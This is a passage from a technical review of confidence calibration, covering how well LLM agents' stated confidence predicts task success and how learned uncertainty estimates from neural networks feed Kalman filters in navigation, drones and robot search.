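The halfway gap is partly due to the wording of the prompt. The team asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, and a search can be useful even in a run that ends with a wrong answer. For one model, the team also tried two prompts about the final answer. The resulting confidence ratings ranked runs much as the original ones did, poorly at first and well at the end, but the team doesn't say whether the new prompts reduced the overconfidence.

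Stated confidence ranked successful runs above failed ones only weakly until the end. Its AUROC, averaged over models and question sets, was 0.60 halfway through, below 0.70 at 90% of the way, and 0.85 at the last step. Combining stated confidence with token scores did not improve the ranking. Of the runs with confidence below 80% at the halfway point, 68% failed, compared with 62% of all runs. Of those below 80% at the end, 95% failed.

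Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained a phrase such as "let me try a different approach", and the average run had 8.5 of these changes. Confidence in a line of search that the agent later abandons provides little information about the final answer. Confidence was more closely related to success after the last change of direction. This held for easy, medium and hard questions separately, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. However, steps after the last change also come later in the run, when the agent has seen more evidence, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

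Coding tasks are another test because commands change files, which makes it harder to start over. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence for three models on the research questions and on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

| Model | Task | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | Coding | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
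| Qwen3.5 27B | Research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Coding | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Coding | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Early confidence was more informative on the coding tasks, where agents changed direction in only half of the runs. This fits the explanation, although coding and research tasks differ in many other ways.

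For research tasks, it is better to let the agent finish and restart if its final confidence is low than to interrupt the run and make the agent reconsider. Restarting gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps. A separate model can give some earlier warning. When GLM-5.1 monitored GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches, its AUROC halfway through was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's own confidence was better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with the monitor's 0.81.

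### Calibrating the run as a whole

Another approach is to estimate a run's chance of success after it ends, using everything that happened. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, compute 48 features from the token probabilities of a finished run. These include how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its values at the beginning and end, and the number of steps. A logistic regression combines the features into one probability. The version below drops features that contribute little.

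| Question set | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, whole-run method | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, whole-run method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the method improved calibration greatly but barely improved the ranking of successful runs above failed ones. It probably learned that agents fail most of these questions and lowered all its estimates. Its Brier score was 0.090, the same as a constant forecast of 10% would get if agents solved a tenth of the questions. Temperature scaling of the final step's token score left ECE at 0.436, since it can't move a report from one side of 50% to the other. On the other two sets, the method also got better at identifying which runs had failed.

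Runs are expensive to collect and label, so the calibration sets are small. With 100 to 400 runs from SimpleQA, the logistic regression had a lower average error than neural networks trained on the same task, and its results varied much less. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) instead estimates a coding agent's chance of success from the internal activations of its language model.

### Training agents to predict their own failure

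Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to forecast the outcome of a run during the run. At each step, Qwen2.5 7B wrote an action and a probability that the whole run would succeed. During training, the agent attempted each task several times and received a reward for each reported probability, based on its Brier score against the outcome of that attempt. The method does not require labels for individual steps.

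In ALFWorld, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward, while the share of successful runs stayed at about 20%. A control that rewarded only the correct format did not improve ECE. But much of the improvement came from lower reported confidence overall, with the average falling from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs are longer. An agent that always reported 5.7% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054.

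The training did improve ranking early in a run, raising AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. To find out why, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. In this comparison, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant improvement. The agent's reports had become better at identifying tasks it was likely to fail, but there was no clear sign that they could identify which attempt at a task was going badly. Such reports can help in deciding which tasks to give to a person, but they are less useful for deciding when to abandon an attempt and restart.

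The same-task comparisons before and after training used only 7 to 13 tasks, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement. In TextWorld, another text game, the trained agent did get better at distinguishing attempts at the same task. Its AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run.

### A belief tracker with a hidden state

A tracking filter can combine the signals from a run as they arrive. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, built one for written solutions to mathematics problems. It assumes that at each step the solution is in one of two hidden states, which can be called on track ($H$) and off track ($L$). A transition matrix gives the probability of moving between them. Suppose it is

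$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.95 & 0.05\\ 0.10 & 0.90\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row means that a solution on track has a 5% chance of going off track at the next step. The bottom row means that one off track has a 10% chance of recovering. If $\pi_{t-1}$ is the current belief that the solution is on track, the tracker makes two calculations at each step:

1. It predicts the next state: $\mu_t = 0.95\,\pi_{t-1} + 0.10\,(1-\pi_{t-1})$.
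2. It observes a signal $o_t$, such as a token score or a phrase that shows the model checking its work, and updates the odds:

$$\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t}=\frac{\mu_t}{1-\mu_t}\cdot\frac{P(o_t\mid H)}{P(o_t\mid L)}$$

The two likelihoods come from calibration problems with known answers. If the belief is 80%, the prediction is 78%, and a new signal that is twice as common on track as off track raises it to 88%.

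The matrix captures the dependence between successive states. With these numbers, an off-track spell lasts ten steps on average, so an early error usually affects later steps, but recovery is possible. The matrix also reduces the weight of older evidence. Starting from even odds, ten signals that each favour success by 2 to 1 would give odds of 1,024 to 1 if the state could never change, but only 20 to 1 with the matrix above.

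The transition matrix doesn't account for dependence between signals. The tracker treats the signals as independent once the state is known, but each signal summarises the text so far, so neighbouring signals share most of their content. If all ten signals in the example repeat one piece of information, the odds should be 2 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the signals are strongly correlated and that the model is wrong in this respect. Tempering the likelihoods would reduce the double counting. The transition matrix can't do this reliably, because how quickly a solution goes off track is unrelated to how much two signals overlap.

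The matrix is also the same at every step by default, whereas real chances of recovery vary. For example, an agent can go back from a wrong web page but can't unsend an email. The training labels never change state within a solution, because Song and colleagues label every step with the correctness of the final answer. A sound first step in a solution that later fails therefore counts as a failure. The "on track" state means only that a step resembles steps from successful solutions, so the mathematics so far may still be wrong.

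For the same reason, the belief can differ from the probability of success. If 85% of solutions in the on-track state succeed and 20% of the others do, a 95% belief that a solution is on track corresponds to an 82% probability of success. Converting one into the other requires further calibration.

One misleading signal can also overturn the belief, as an outlier does in an ordinary Kalman filter. If the belief is 95% and the next signal appears to be 1,000 times as common off track as on track, the belief falls to 1%. Capping the evidence from any one signal at 39 to 1, as in the earlier cap on reported probabilities, would leave it at about 20%.

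### Better probabilities but worse ranking

Song and colleagues tested the tracker on nine combinations of models and mathematics problems. When its only signal was a numerical score, such as one based on token probabilities, the tracker had a better Brier score than a moving average of that signal in all nine combinations, but a lower AUROC than the best simple baseline in eight. The contrast was greatest on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, where its Brier score was 0.182 better and its AUROC was 0.107 worse.

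These comparisons use different baselines, which exaggerates the contrast. The tracker's Brier score is compared only with the moving average's, while its AUROC is compared with the best of several methods, including one that uses text length. In several combinations, the tracker's Brier score was no better than that of a simpler method that recalibrates the last score. The contrast is still partly real, because recalibration can improve the Brier score but not the ranking.

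Using phrases in the text sometimes improved the ranking. On the hardest level of MATH-500, another set of competition problems, a tracker using markers for calculation, correction and uncertainty had an AUROC 0.110 above the best simple baseline. It was still 0.069 ahead when Song and colleagues added to the comparison a flexible classifier with access to the same kinds of information. On AIME, none of the signals they tried beat the baselines. The uncertainty there is large, with a 95% interval of −0.28 to +0.36 for the difference in AUROC between one version of the tracker and a simple baseline.

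The tracker is not yet good enough to decide which solutions to stop early. On RIMO-N, a set of olympiad problems, stopping solutions to which the tracker assigned low beliefs saved about half the computation used on wrong answers, but it also stopped 45% to 51% of the solutions that would have been right. All of these tests used written reasoning, so they don't show how the tracker would handle an agent whose tools can fail or return false information.

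### How task difficulty and run length distort the results

The experiments on persuasion and social pressure use the same question with and without the added conversation, so a change in confidence can be attributed to that conversation. Most studies of agents compare runs that differ in many ways, so high confidence may accompany success because the task is easy, because that particular attempt is going well, or because the run is nearly over.

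Confidence scores can have a high AUROC just because they track how difficult each question is. This happened in the simulation by Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, where confidence depended on the question but not on the answer. Comparing attempts at the same task removes this effect, but only tasks with both successes and failures can be used, which is why Hathidara's comparison included so few tasks.

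Run length can be just as misleading, because a successful agent stops when it finishes the task, while a failing one often continues to the step limit. A late step therefore probably belongs to a failed run. In Hathidara's recorded runs from three environments, a predictor that used only the step number and output length had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, compared with 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85 for the trained agents' confidence. Lin and colleagues also found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Comparing reports at the same step removes much of this effect, although the runs still going at a late step, such as step 40, are not a representative sample.

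Li, Yu and colleagues measured progress as a percentage of the run, so they could locate the halfway point only after a run had ended. Someone watching an agent at step 15 doesn't know whether the run will last 16 steps or 60, so they can't directly apply a rule based on "halfway" to a live run. Averaging over all steps can hide overconfidence late in runs, as Lin and colleagues found when they separated their results by step.

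These studies use benchmark questions or simulated environments in which the researchers could check the outcome, and the conversations are scripted. None of the studies includes data from deployed systems. Lin and colleagues note that there are few direct measurements of how strongly deployed agents' errors in successive steps depend on each other.

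## Tests of AI models used as sensors in navigation and robotics

A vision network in a car or an aircraft works as a sensor. It turns each image into an estimated position or angle with a confidence report, and a Kalman filter combines these with other measurements. Miscalibrated reports, outliers and shared errors can all occur together in the network's output.

### The first filters with learned confidence reports

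Engineers have usually given a Kalman filter one fixed covariance $R$ for each sensor, calculated from that sensor's past errors. This suits a sensor whose errors are about equally large everywhere, but a network can be accurate on one image and far off on the next. In 2017, Kendall and Gal showed how to train a network to report a variance with each output. In *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019), Russell and Reale trained networks to report a full covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which also describes how errors in different coordinates are correlated, and used each frame's $\Sigma$ as the filter's $R$.

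They trained the reports in two ways. The direct method fits them to the network's errors $e$ one frame at a time, by minimising the log score of a normal distribution:

$$\tfrac12\, e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e + \tfrac12 \ln|\Sigma|$$

The other method passes the confidence reports through the Kalman filter and adjusts them to reduce the error of the filter's final estimate. Each experiment kept the network's position estimates the same and changed only the reports.

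One experiment used simulated videos of an object moving at constant velocity. With a fixed covariance, the average error in the estimated velocity was 2.00 mm/s. Learned variances without correlations lowered it to 1.87 mm/s, and a full learned covariance lowered it to 1.36 mm/s. Training through the filter made no real difference here (1.37 mm/s). The object's orientation changed at random in every frame, which probably kept successive errors close to independent.

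The other experiment used KITTI, a set of recordings from a car driving on real roads. The network compared two neighbouring video frames to estimate how far the car had moved and turned, and the filter combined these estimates with data from a motion sensor. The network's errors at adjacent times were highly correlated, which Russell and Reale say can happen when, for example, an object blocks part of the view in several frames. The table shows the errors per pair of frames for a standard Kalman filter and for one that models time-correlated noise.

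| Confidence reports | Angle, standard filter | Position, standard filter | Angle, time-correlated filter | Position, time-correlated filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed covariance | 0.239° | 0.147 m | 0.233° | 0.136 m |
| Learned variances, direct training | 0.205° | 0.163 m | 0.188° | 0.128 m |
| Learned covariance, direct training | 0.183° | 0.162 m | 0.163° | 0.129 m |
| Learned covariance, trained through the filter | 0.171° | 0.138 m | 0.155° | 0.128 m |

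In the standard filter, the directly trained reports led to larger position errors than the fixed covariance did. Direct training makes each report accurate for its own frame, but the filter treats every frame as new evidence. If an error persists for ten frames, the ten measurements carry only as much information as one, but the filter counts them as ten. A fixed covariance has the same problem, but it averages over easy and hard frames, so it overstates the variance of easy ones, which probably offsets some of the overcounting.

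The directly trained reports did reduce the angle errors. Russell and Reale note that the recordings fit the filter's assumption of constant speed fairly well but not its assumption of constant rotation. Giving the network too much weight therefore probably did less harm for angles, which the filter itself predicted poorly.

Training through the filter made the network report larger variances for measurements whose errors were highly correlated over time, and the position error fell to 0.138 m. Increasing the measurement variance $R$ has the same effect as tempering the likelihood. However, the reported variances no longer describe how far off a single measurement is. They also depend on the frame rate, because errors are more correlated when frames are closer together.

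The time-correlated filter includes the persistent error in its state, like the error $b_t$ in the earlier model of a repeated measurement. All the methods improved, and the directly trained covariance nearly caught up, with a position error of 0.129 m. The test used only four drives, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

Engineers still inflate the noise in newer systems. In *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026), removing the inflation step raised the filter's normalised squared error from 20.6 to 78.7 and the error in the estimated relative orbit from 7.4% to 33.8%.

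### Runway corners under three kinds of noise

Some networks report features in the image instead of a position, so another algorithm has to convert the uncertainty. For their runway-landing system, Valentin and colleagues compared three estimators that turn the four corner locations into an aircraft position with its own covariance, using simulated positions several kilometres from the runway:

- The sampling estimator adds random noise to the corners, solves for the position by least squares, and repeats this 100 to 500 times. The spread of the solutions gives the covariance.
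- The linear estimator solves for the position once. It then assumes that small shifts in the corners move the position in proportion, which gives a covariance of $(J^\top \Sigma^{-1} J)^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the corner errors and $J$ contains the rates of change.
- The Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) estimator draws positions from the Bayesian posterior, using the full noise distribution.

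The linear estimator took 0.4 milliseconds. The other two took between 53 and 311, depending on the number of samples.

| Noise at the corners | Linear | Sampling | MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent between corners, normal | Calibrated | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Correlated between corners, correlation modelled | Calibrated | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Correlated between corners, correlation ignored | Overconfident | Overconfident | Overconfident |
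| Independent, long-tailed | Overconfident or biased | Calibrated | Calibrated and sharper |

More computation helped with long-tailed noise, though not when the noise model left out the correlation. In the long-tailed case, a quarter of the errors had three times the usual standard deviation. The linear estimator, which assumes normal noise, failed. The sampling estimator remained calibrated, but it fits by least squares, so a badly placed corner pulls the solution and widens the spread. The MCMC estimator limited that pull by using the long-tailed distribution itself. However, it was given the exact distribution of the planted noise, which nobody knows for a real network.

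Errors in successive video frames are also correlated over time. Valentin and colleagues propose either using only measurements far enough apart or using a filter for time-correlated noise, as Russell and Reale did. For the real landing approach described earlier, Valentin and colleagues spaced out the measurements. After one second, the correlation between errors had fallen below a third of its maximum. That could still matter in principle, since a correlation of one third between consecutive measurements would halve the information in a long series of measurements of a fixed quantity.

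The filter made the estimates about twice as sharp, but only the separate coordinates stayed calibrated, not the full position. Valentin and colleagues attribute this to errors that filtering introduced in the covariances between coordinates. A single approach is also a small sample for judging calibration. The one-second gap between estimates does leave ample time for the slower estimators, even at 311 milliseconds.

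### Spoken descriptions as measurements

*Language as a Sensor* (Naveen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to speech. A robot has a map of the furniture in a building, and someone says, "I left my backpack on the table." The backpack is not on the map, so the system has to turn the sentence into a probability distribution over the backpack's possible positions and combine it with the camera data.

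The sentence leaves open which table the speaker means and where on it the backpack lies. The Language Sensor Model handles these questions separately. A large language model, GPT-5.2, lists up to five pieces of furniture that the speaker could mean and gives each a weight $w_i$. A smaller network, trained on examples, then predicts a normal distribution around each one. For a position $m$ and a sentence $L$, the result is a mixture:

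$$p(m \mid L) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal N(m;\ \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Two possible tables therefore produce two peaks, not one peak on the floor between them.

To test calibration, Naveen and colleagues specified for every method which piece of furniture was meant, so each had to estimate only the object's position. The test used 2,058 descriptions for scenes like those used in training and another 2,058 for new ones. The ANEES values below are divided by three, the number of coordinates, so the target is 1.

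| Method | Typical error, familiar scenes | ANEES, familiar scenes | Typical error, new scenes | ANEES, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model states position and spread | 1.78 m | 24 | 3.68 m | 57 |
| Same, with variances rescaled | 1.78 m | 1.4 | 3.68 m | 3.3 |
| Vision-language model with an overhead picture | 2.27 m | 17 | 2.79 m | 27 |
| 3D-ViSTA, an older network retrained for the task | 1.55 m | 1.6 | 3.66 m | 3.0 |
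| Language Sensor Model | 0.71 m | 0.6 | 1.46 m | 1.1 |

An ANEES of 24 means that the stated spreads would have to be about five times as large to match the errors on average. The standard deviation of the values was almost ten times their mean, so a few very large errors account for much of the average.

The prompt may also have contributed. It suggested a standard deviation of 5 to 20 centimetres for relations like "on" and "in", but an object on a table can easily be half a metre from the middle, so a language model that followed this suggestion would often be overconfident.

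Rescaling multiplied all the variances by about 17, which was nearly enough for familiar scenes but far too little for new ones. When a description fitted several pieces of furniture, the same factor was too large, and the ANEES fell to between 0.03 and 0.2. One outlier caused the same problem in the earlier rescaling example. Rescaling also doesn't make the estimated positions more accurate.

The Language Sensor Model reported slightly too much uncertainty in familiar scenes, which put it just outside the range that Naveen and colleagues count as calibrated. Another weakness of the complete system is that GPT-5.2's lists included only 80% of the furniture that fitted the description. If the right piece is missing from the list, the mixture has no peak at that piece.

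### When overconfident language is worse than none

Naveen and colleagues then combined each method's output with camera images. They replayed the same recorded exploration for every method and measured information gain, which is the logarithm of the probability the system gave the true position divided by the probability a uniform guess would give it. The table covers the 44 runs in which the object appeared on camera at least once. A run counts as a miss if the true position's final probability was below that of a uniform guess.

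| Source of language estimates | Mean information gain | Probability on the object | Distance from best guess to object | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (camera only) | −0.60 | 0.6% | 5.52 m | 80% |
| Language model, whole mixture at once | −6.22 | 9.5% | 2.35 m | 52% |
| Language model, one piece of furniture at a time | −1.85 | 13.0% | 2.25 m | 39% |
| Vision-language model | −2.26 | 4.6% | 2.45 m | 50% |
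| Language Sensor Model | +3.77 | 22.3% | 1.41 m | 5% |

Measured by information gain, all three overconfident methods left the robot worse off than ignoring language would have. A gain of −6.22 corresponds to a probability about 500 times lower than a uniform guess would give. An overconfident normal distribution can easily cause this. If the stated standard deviation is 20 centimetres and the backpack is 1.5 metres from the predicted position, the density there is $e^{-28}$ times its peak value, and later camera images may not be enough to correct the error.

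In the other columns, however, the same three methods put at least seven times as much probability on the object as the camera alone, more than halved the distance to it, and missed less often. Information gain is a log score, so a few confident misses can outweigh many good estimates. A robot that just drives to the most likely spot would probably have done better with any of these methods than without language. The case against them is strongest for a robot that uses the whole distribution, for example to decide which rooms it no longer needs to search. Even by information gain, only the first method was clearly worse than the camera alone, while the other two differed from it by about the margins of error.

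In another 10 runs, the camera never detected the object. The camera alone had an information gain of −5.20, and every language method did better. The Language Sensor Model was again the only method with a positive average, at +1.65.

The earlier cap on reported probabilities would also limit the damage here. If the system assumed a 5% chance that a description is worthless and spread that 5% evenly over the map, a single description could lower any place's probability by at most a factor of about 20, a loss of 3 units of information gain.

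The cap would not solve the problem of repeated descriptions. Naveen and colleagues assume that descriptions $L_j$ and images $Z$ are independent once the true position is known, so the system multiplies them:

$$b(m) \;\propto\; P(Z \mid m)\,\prod_j p(m \mid L_j)$$

Someone who misremembers where the backpack is will probably make the same mistake when asked again, and the system would count the second answer as new evidence. Different speakers' descriptions can share errors too, because they all pass through the same language model and map. For example, if the map shows a table in the wrong place, every description that mentions the table is off by the same amount.

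The formula also assumes that every position is equally likely beforehand. If the network has learned where people usually leave backpacks, the formula counts that knowledge again with each new description. The test protocol provides one description of the object before the robot explores, so the results don't show how much harm this repeated counting would do.

### Rejecting and down-weighting a network's outliers

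A filter that takes measurements from a neural network can look for bad ones by comparing each measurement with the filter's prediction or by checking the uncertainty the network reported for it. *Reformulating AI-based Multi-Object Relative State Estimation for Aleatoric Uncertainty-based Outlier Rejection* (Jantos, Delama and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. Its network estimates the position and orientation of known objects, such as a mug or a power drill, and a Kalman filter uses these estimates to locate a moving camera.

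The comparison with the prediction is a chi-squared test. For a difference $r$ between measurement and prediction, the filter computes

$$d^2 = r^\top S^{-1} r, \qquad S = HP^-H^\top + R$$

and rejects the measurement if $d^2$ is too large. The alternative ignores $r$ and rejects a measurement if the network's reported uncertainty is above a fixed limit. Either rule can reject the whole measurement or only its position or orientation. The table gives averages over ten simulated flights, leaving out those in which the filter lost track completely.

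| Covariance | Rejection rule | Position error | Position ANEES | Flights lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 0.607 m | 167 | 4 |
| Fixed | Chi-squared, whole | 0.193 m | 25 | 0 |
| Predicted | None | 0.305 m | 96 | 3 |
| Predicted | Chi-squared, whole | 0.153 m | 20 | 0 |
| Predicted | Chi-squared, parts | 0.120 m | 8.9 | 1 |
| Predicted | Uncertainty limit, whole | 0.152 m | 6.5 | 3 |
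| Predicted | Uncertainty limit, parts | 0.107 m | 6.0 | 0 |

Using the network's predicted variances as $R$ helped, but not enough unless the filter also rejected some data. When the filter rejected every whole measurement that exceeded an uncertainty limit, it failed on three flights. Jantos and colleagues explain that rejecting too much leaves the filter with only its motion sensor, whose errors build up. Rejecting only the uncertain part of a measurement worked better. For instance, when the mug's handle is out of sight, the network can't determine which way the mug is facing, but it can still estimate the mug's position.

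This required a change to the filter. An earlier version converted each measurement into the camera's position as seen from the object, so any error in orientation also caused an error in position. In simulations with position noise of 1 centimetre and orientation noise of 20 degrees, the average position error was 2.54 metres with the old version and 0.37 metres with the new one.

The best method's average lead over the chi-squared test on whole measurements depends heavily on a single flight, without which it would fall from 4.6 to 1.6 centimetres. The method is also still overconfident, since an ANEES of 6.0 means that the filter's standard deviations are about 2.4 times too small. Its limits of 10 centimetres and 10 degrees came from separate simulations, and other objects or cameras might need different ones.

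Down-weighting outliers avoids a sharp cutoff. *Robust Tightly-Coupled Filter-Based Monocular Visual-Inertial State Estimation and Graph-Based Evaluation* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a racing drone that locates itself by the corners of the gates it flies through. If $d$ is above a threshold $\tau$, the filter replaces $R$ with $R\,d/\tau$. The influence of a bad detection then levels off, as it does under the Huber loss. Unlike WoLF, this method accounts for the uncertainty of the prediction, because $d$ depends on $S$. However, it does not use the network's confidence scores for each corner.

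On detections from a drone race, a filter with no protection against outliers soon placed the drone outside the track. A filter that rejected outliers with a chi-squared test was slightly more stable but still drifted considerably in places, while one that down-weighted them stayed close to the reference path. One likely reason is that correct detections look like outliers once the estimate has drifted. The chi-squared test then discards them, while down-weighting still lets them pull the estimate back. The comparison comes from a plot of one flight, so it doesn't show how often each method would fail.

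### Whether a network's own variance can flag its worst errors

An uncertainty limit works only if the network reports high uncertainty when it is badly wrong. When the mug's handle was hidden, the reported uncertainty in orientation rose with the actual error, but this is a favourable case because the cause of the error is visible in the image.

*EndoSERV* (2026) presents a system for steering a small robot through the body's passages. Discarding the least confident 10% of the network's predictions lowered the error in the estimated path by 7%, and discarding 40% lowered it by 14%. If the path error is a simple average over predictions, the least confident tenth had errors about 1.6 times the overall average, and the next tenth about 1.2 times. Less confident predictions therefore had larger errors on average, but low confidence did not isolate a small group of extreme errors.

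An unfamiliar image can produce a large error without a large reported variance. Russell and Reale randomly changed the colours in their simulated videos, a change the network had not seen in training. With the reported covariance alone, the average velocity error was 1.87 mm/s. They then ran the network several times with random parts switched off and added the spread of its answers to the reported covariance, which lowered the error to 1.56 mm/s. A covariance trained on the altered images themselves gave 1.46 mm/s, so the combined covariance came fairly close to the best possible result.

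Errors that build up over time may not be visible in a single image. *MUSE* (Kim, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four systems that track a drone's movement. On three of them, two earlier methods that predict the covariance from images were less well calibrated than a simple normal distribution fitted to past errors. The exception was the fourth system, where the methods were compared with the filter's own covariance, which was badly calibrated.

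The *MUSE* network takes a sequence of camera images, motion-sensor readings and position estimates as input. On a set of difficult flights, its reported spreads differed from the actual errors by an average of 68% when it was given only images, and by 36% when it was also given the estimated path.

Even a well-trained variance estimate can be too low when a network mistakes one gate for another. If the image is sharp, there is no noise to raise the variance, yet all four corners are wrong together. Comparing the measurement with the filter's prediction can catch this mistake if the prediction is still good, so a filter that uses both the variance and this comparison is more likely to catch errors than one that uses either alone. Russell and Reale also warn that training with a normal distribution can make the network greatly underestimate the probability of large errors. They suggest the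 Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, as a possible remedy.

### Recordings, simulators and robots

Recorded data preserve how real errors depend on each other over time, and researchers can run the same errors through many filters. The KITTI comparison depends on this, since a simulation with fresh noise in every frame would have hidden the harm from treating frames as independent. Dolatabadi, Ayar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization*, used the same recordings for a network that predicts how badly a laser scan will match a map. Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026), in *Unscented KalmanNet*, tested learned noise covariances on 11 recorded drone flights, each time training on ten and testing on the other. The average position error fell by 22%. But recordings can't show how a wrong position estimate would change where the vehicle goes, and so what its camera sees next.

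Simulators provide exact ground truth and let researchers change one thing at a time. This allowed Valentin and colleagues to attribute overconfidence to a missing correlation, and Jantos and colleagues to separate errors in orientation from errors in position. However, the network in the object-tracking study was trained on 100,000 images from the same simulation software that produced the test flights. The study therefore didn't test the network's variance reports under real lighting or with a real camera, and they might flag errors less reliably outside the simulator.

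Robot trials show whether a complete system works with real sensors and limited computing time, but researchers usually run only a few. Naveen and colleagues report an average information gain of +4.34 over three episodes with a four-legged Spot robot. This result is encouraging, but three episodes are too few to establish calibration or the rate of rare failures.

Azhari and colleagues' drone flew at up to 20.9 metres per second in a competition, and its estimated position differed from the reference path by 0.152 metres on average. The track had no motion-capture system, so the reference path was computed afterwards by reprocessing the whole flight with the same gate map and corner detections as the estimate. References computed this way were accurate to 0.06 metres in an indoor arena with motion capture. At the race, however, an error in the gate map could have shifted the estimate and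 the reference together without showing up in the comparison.
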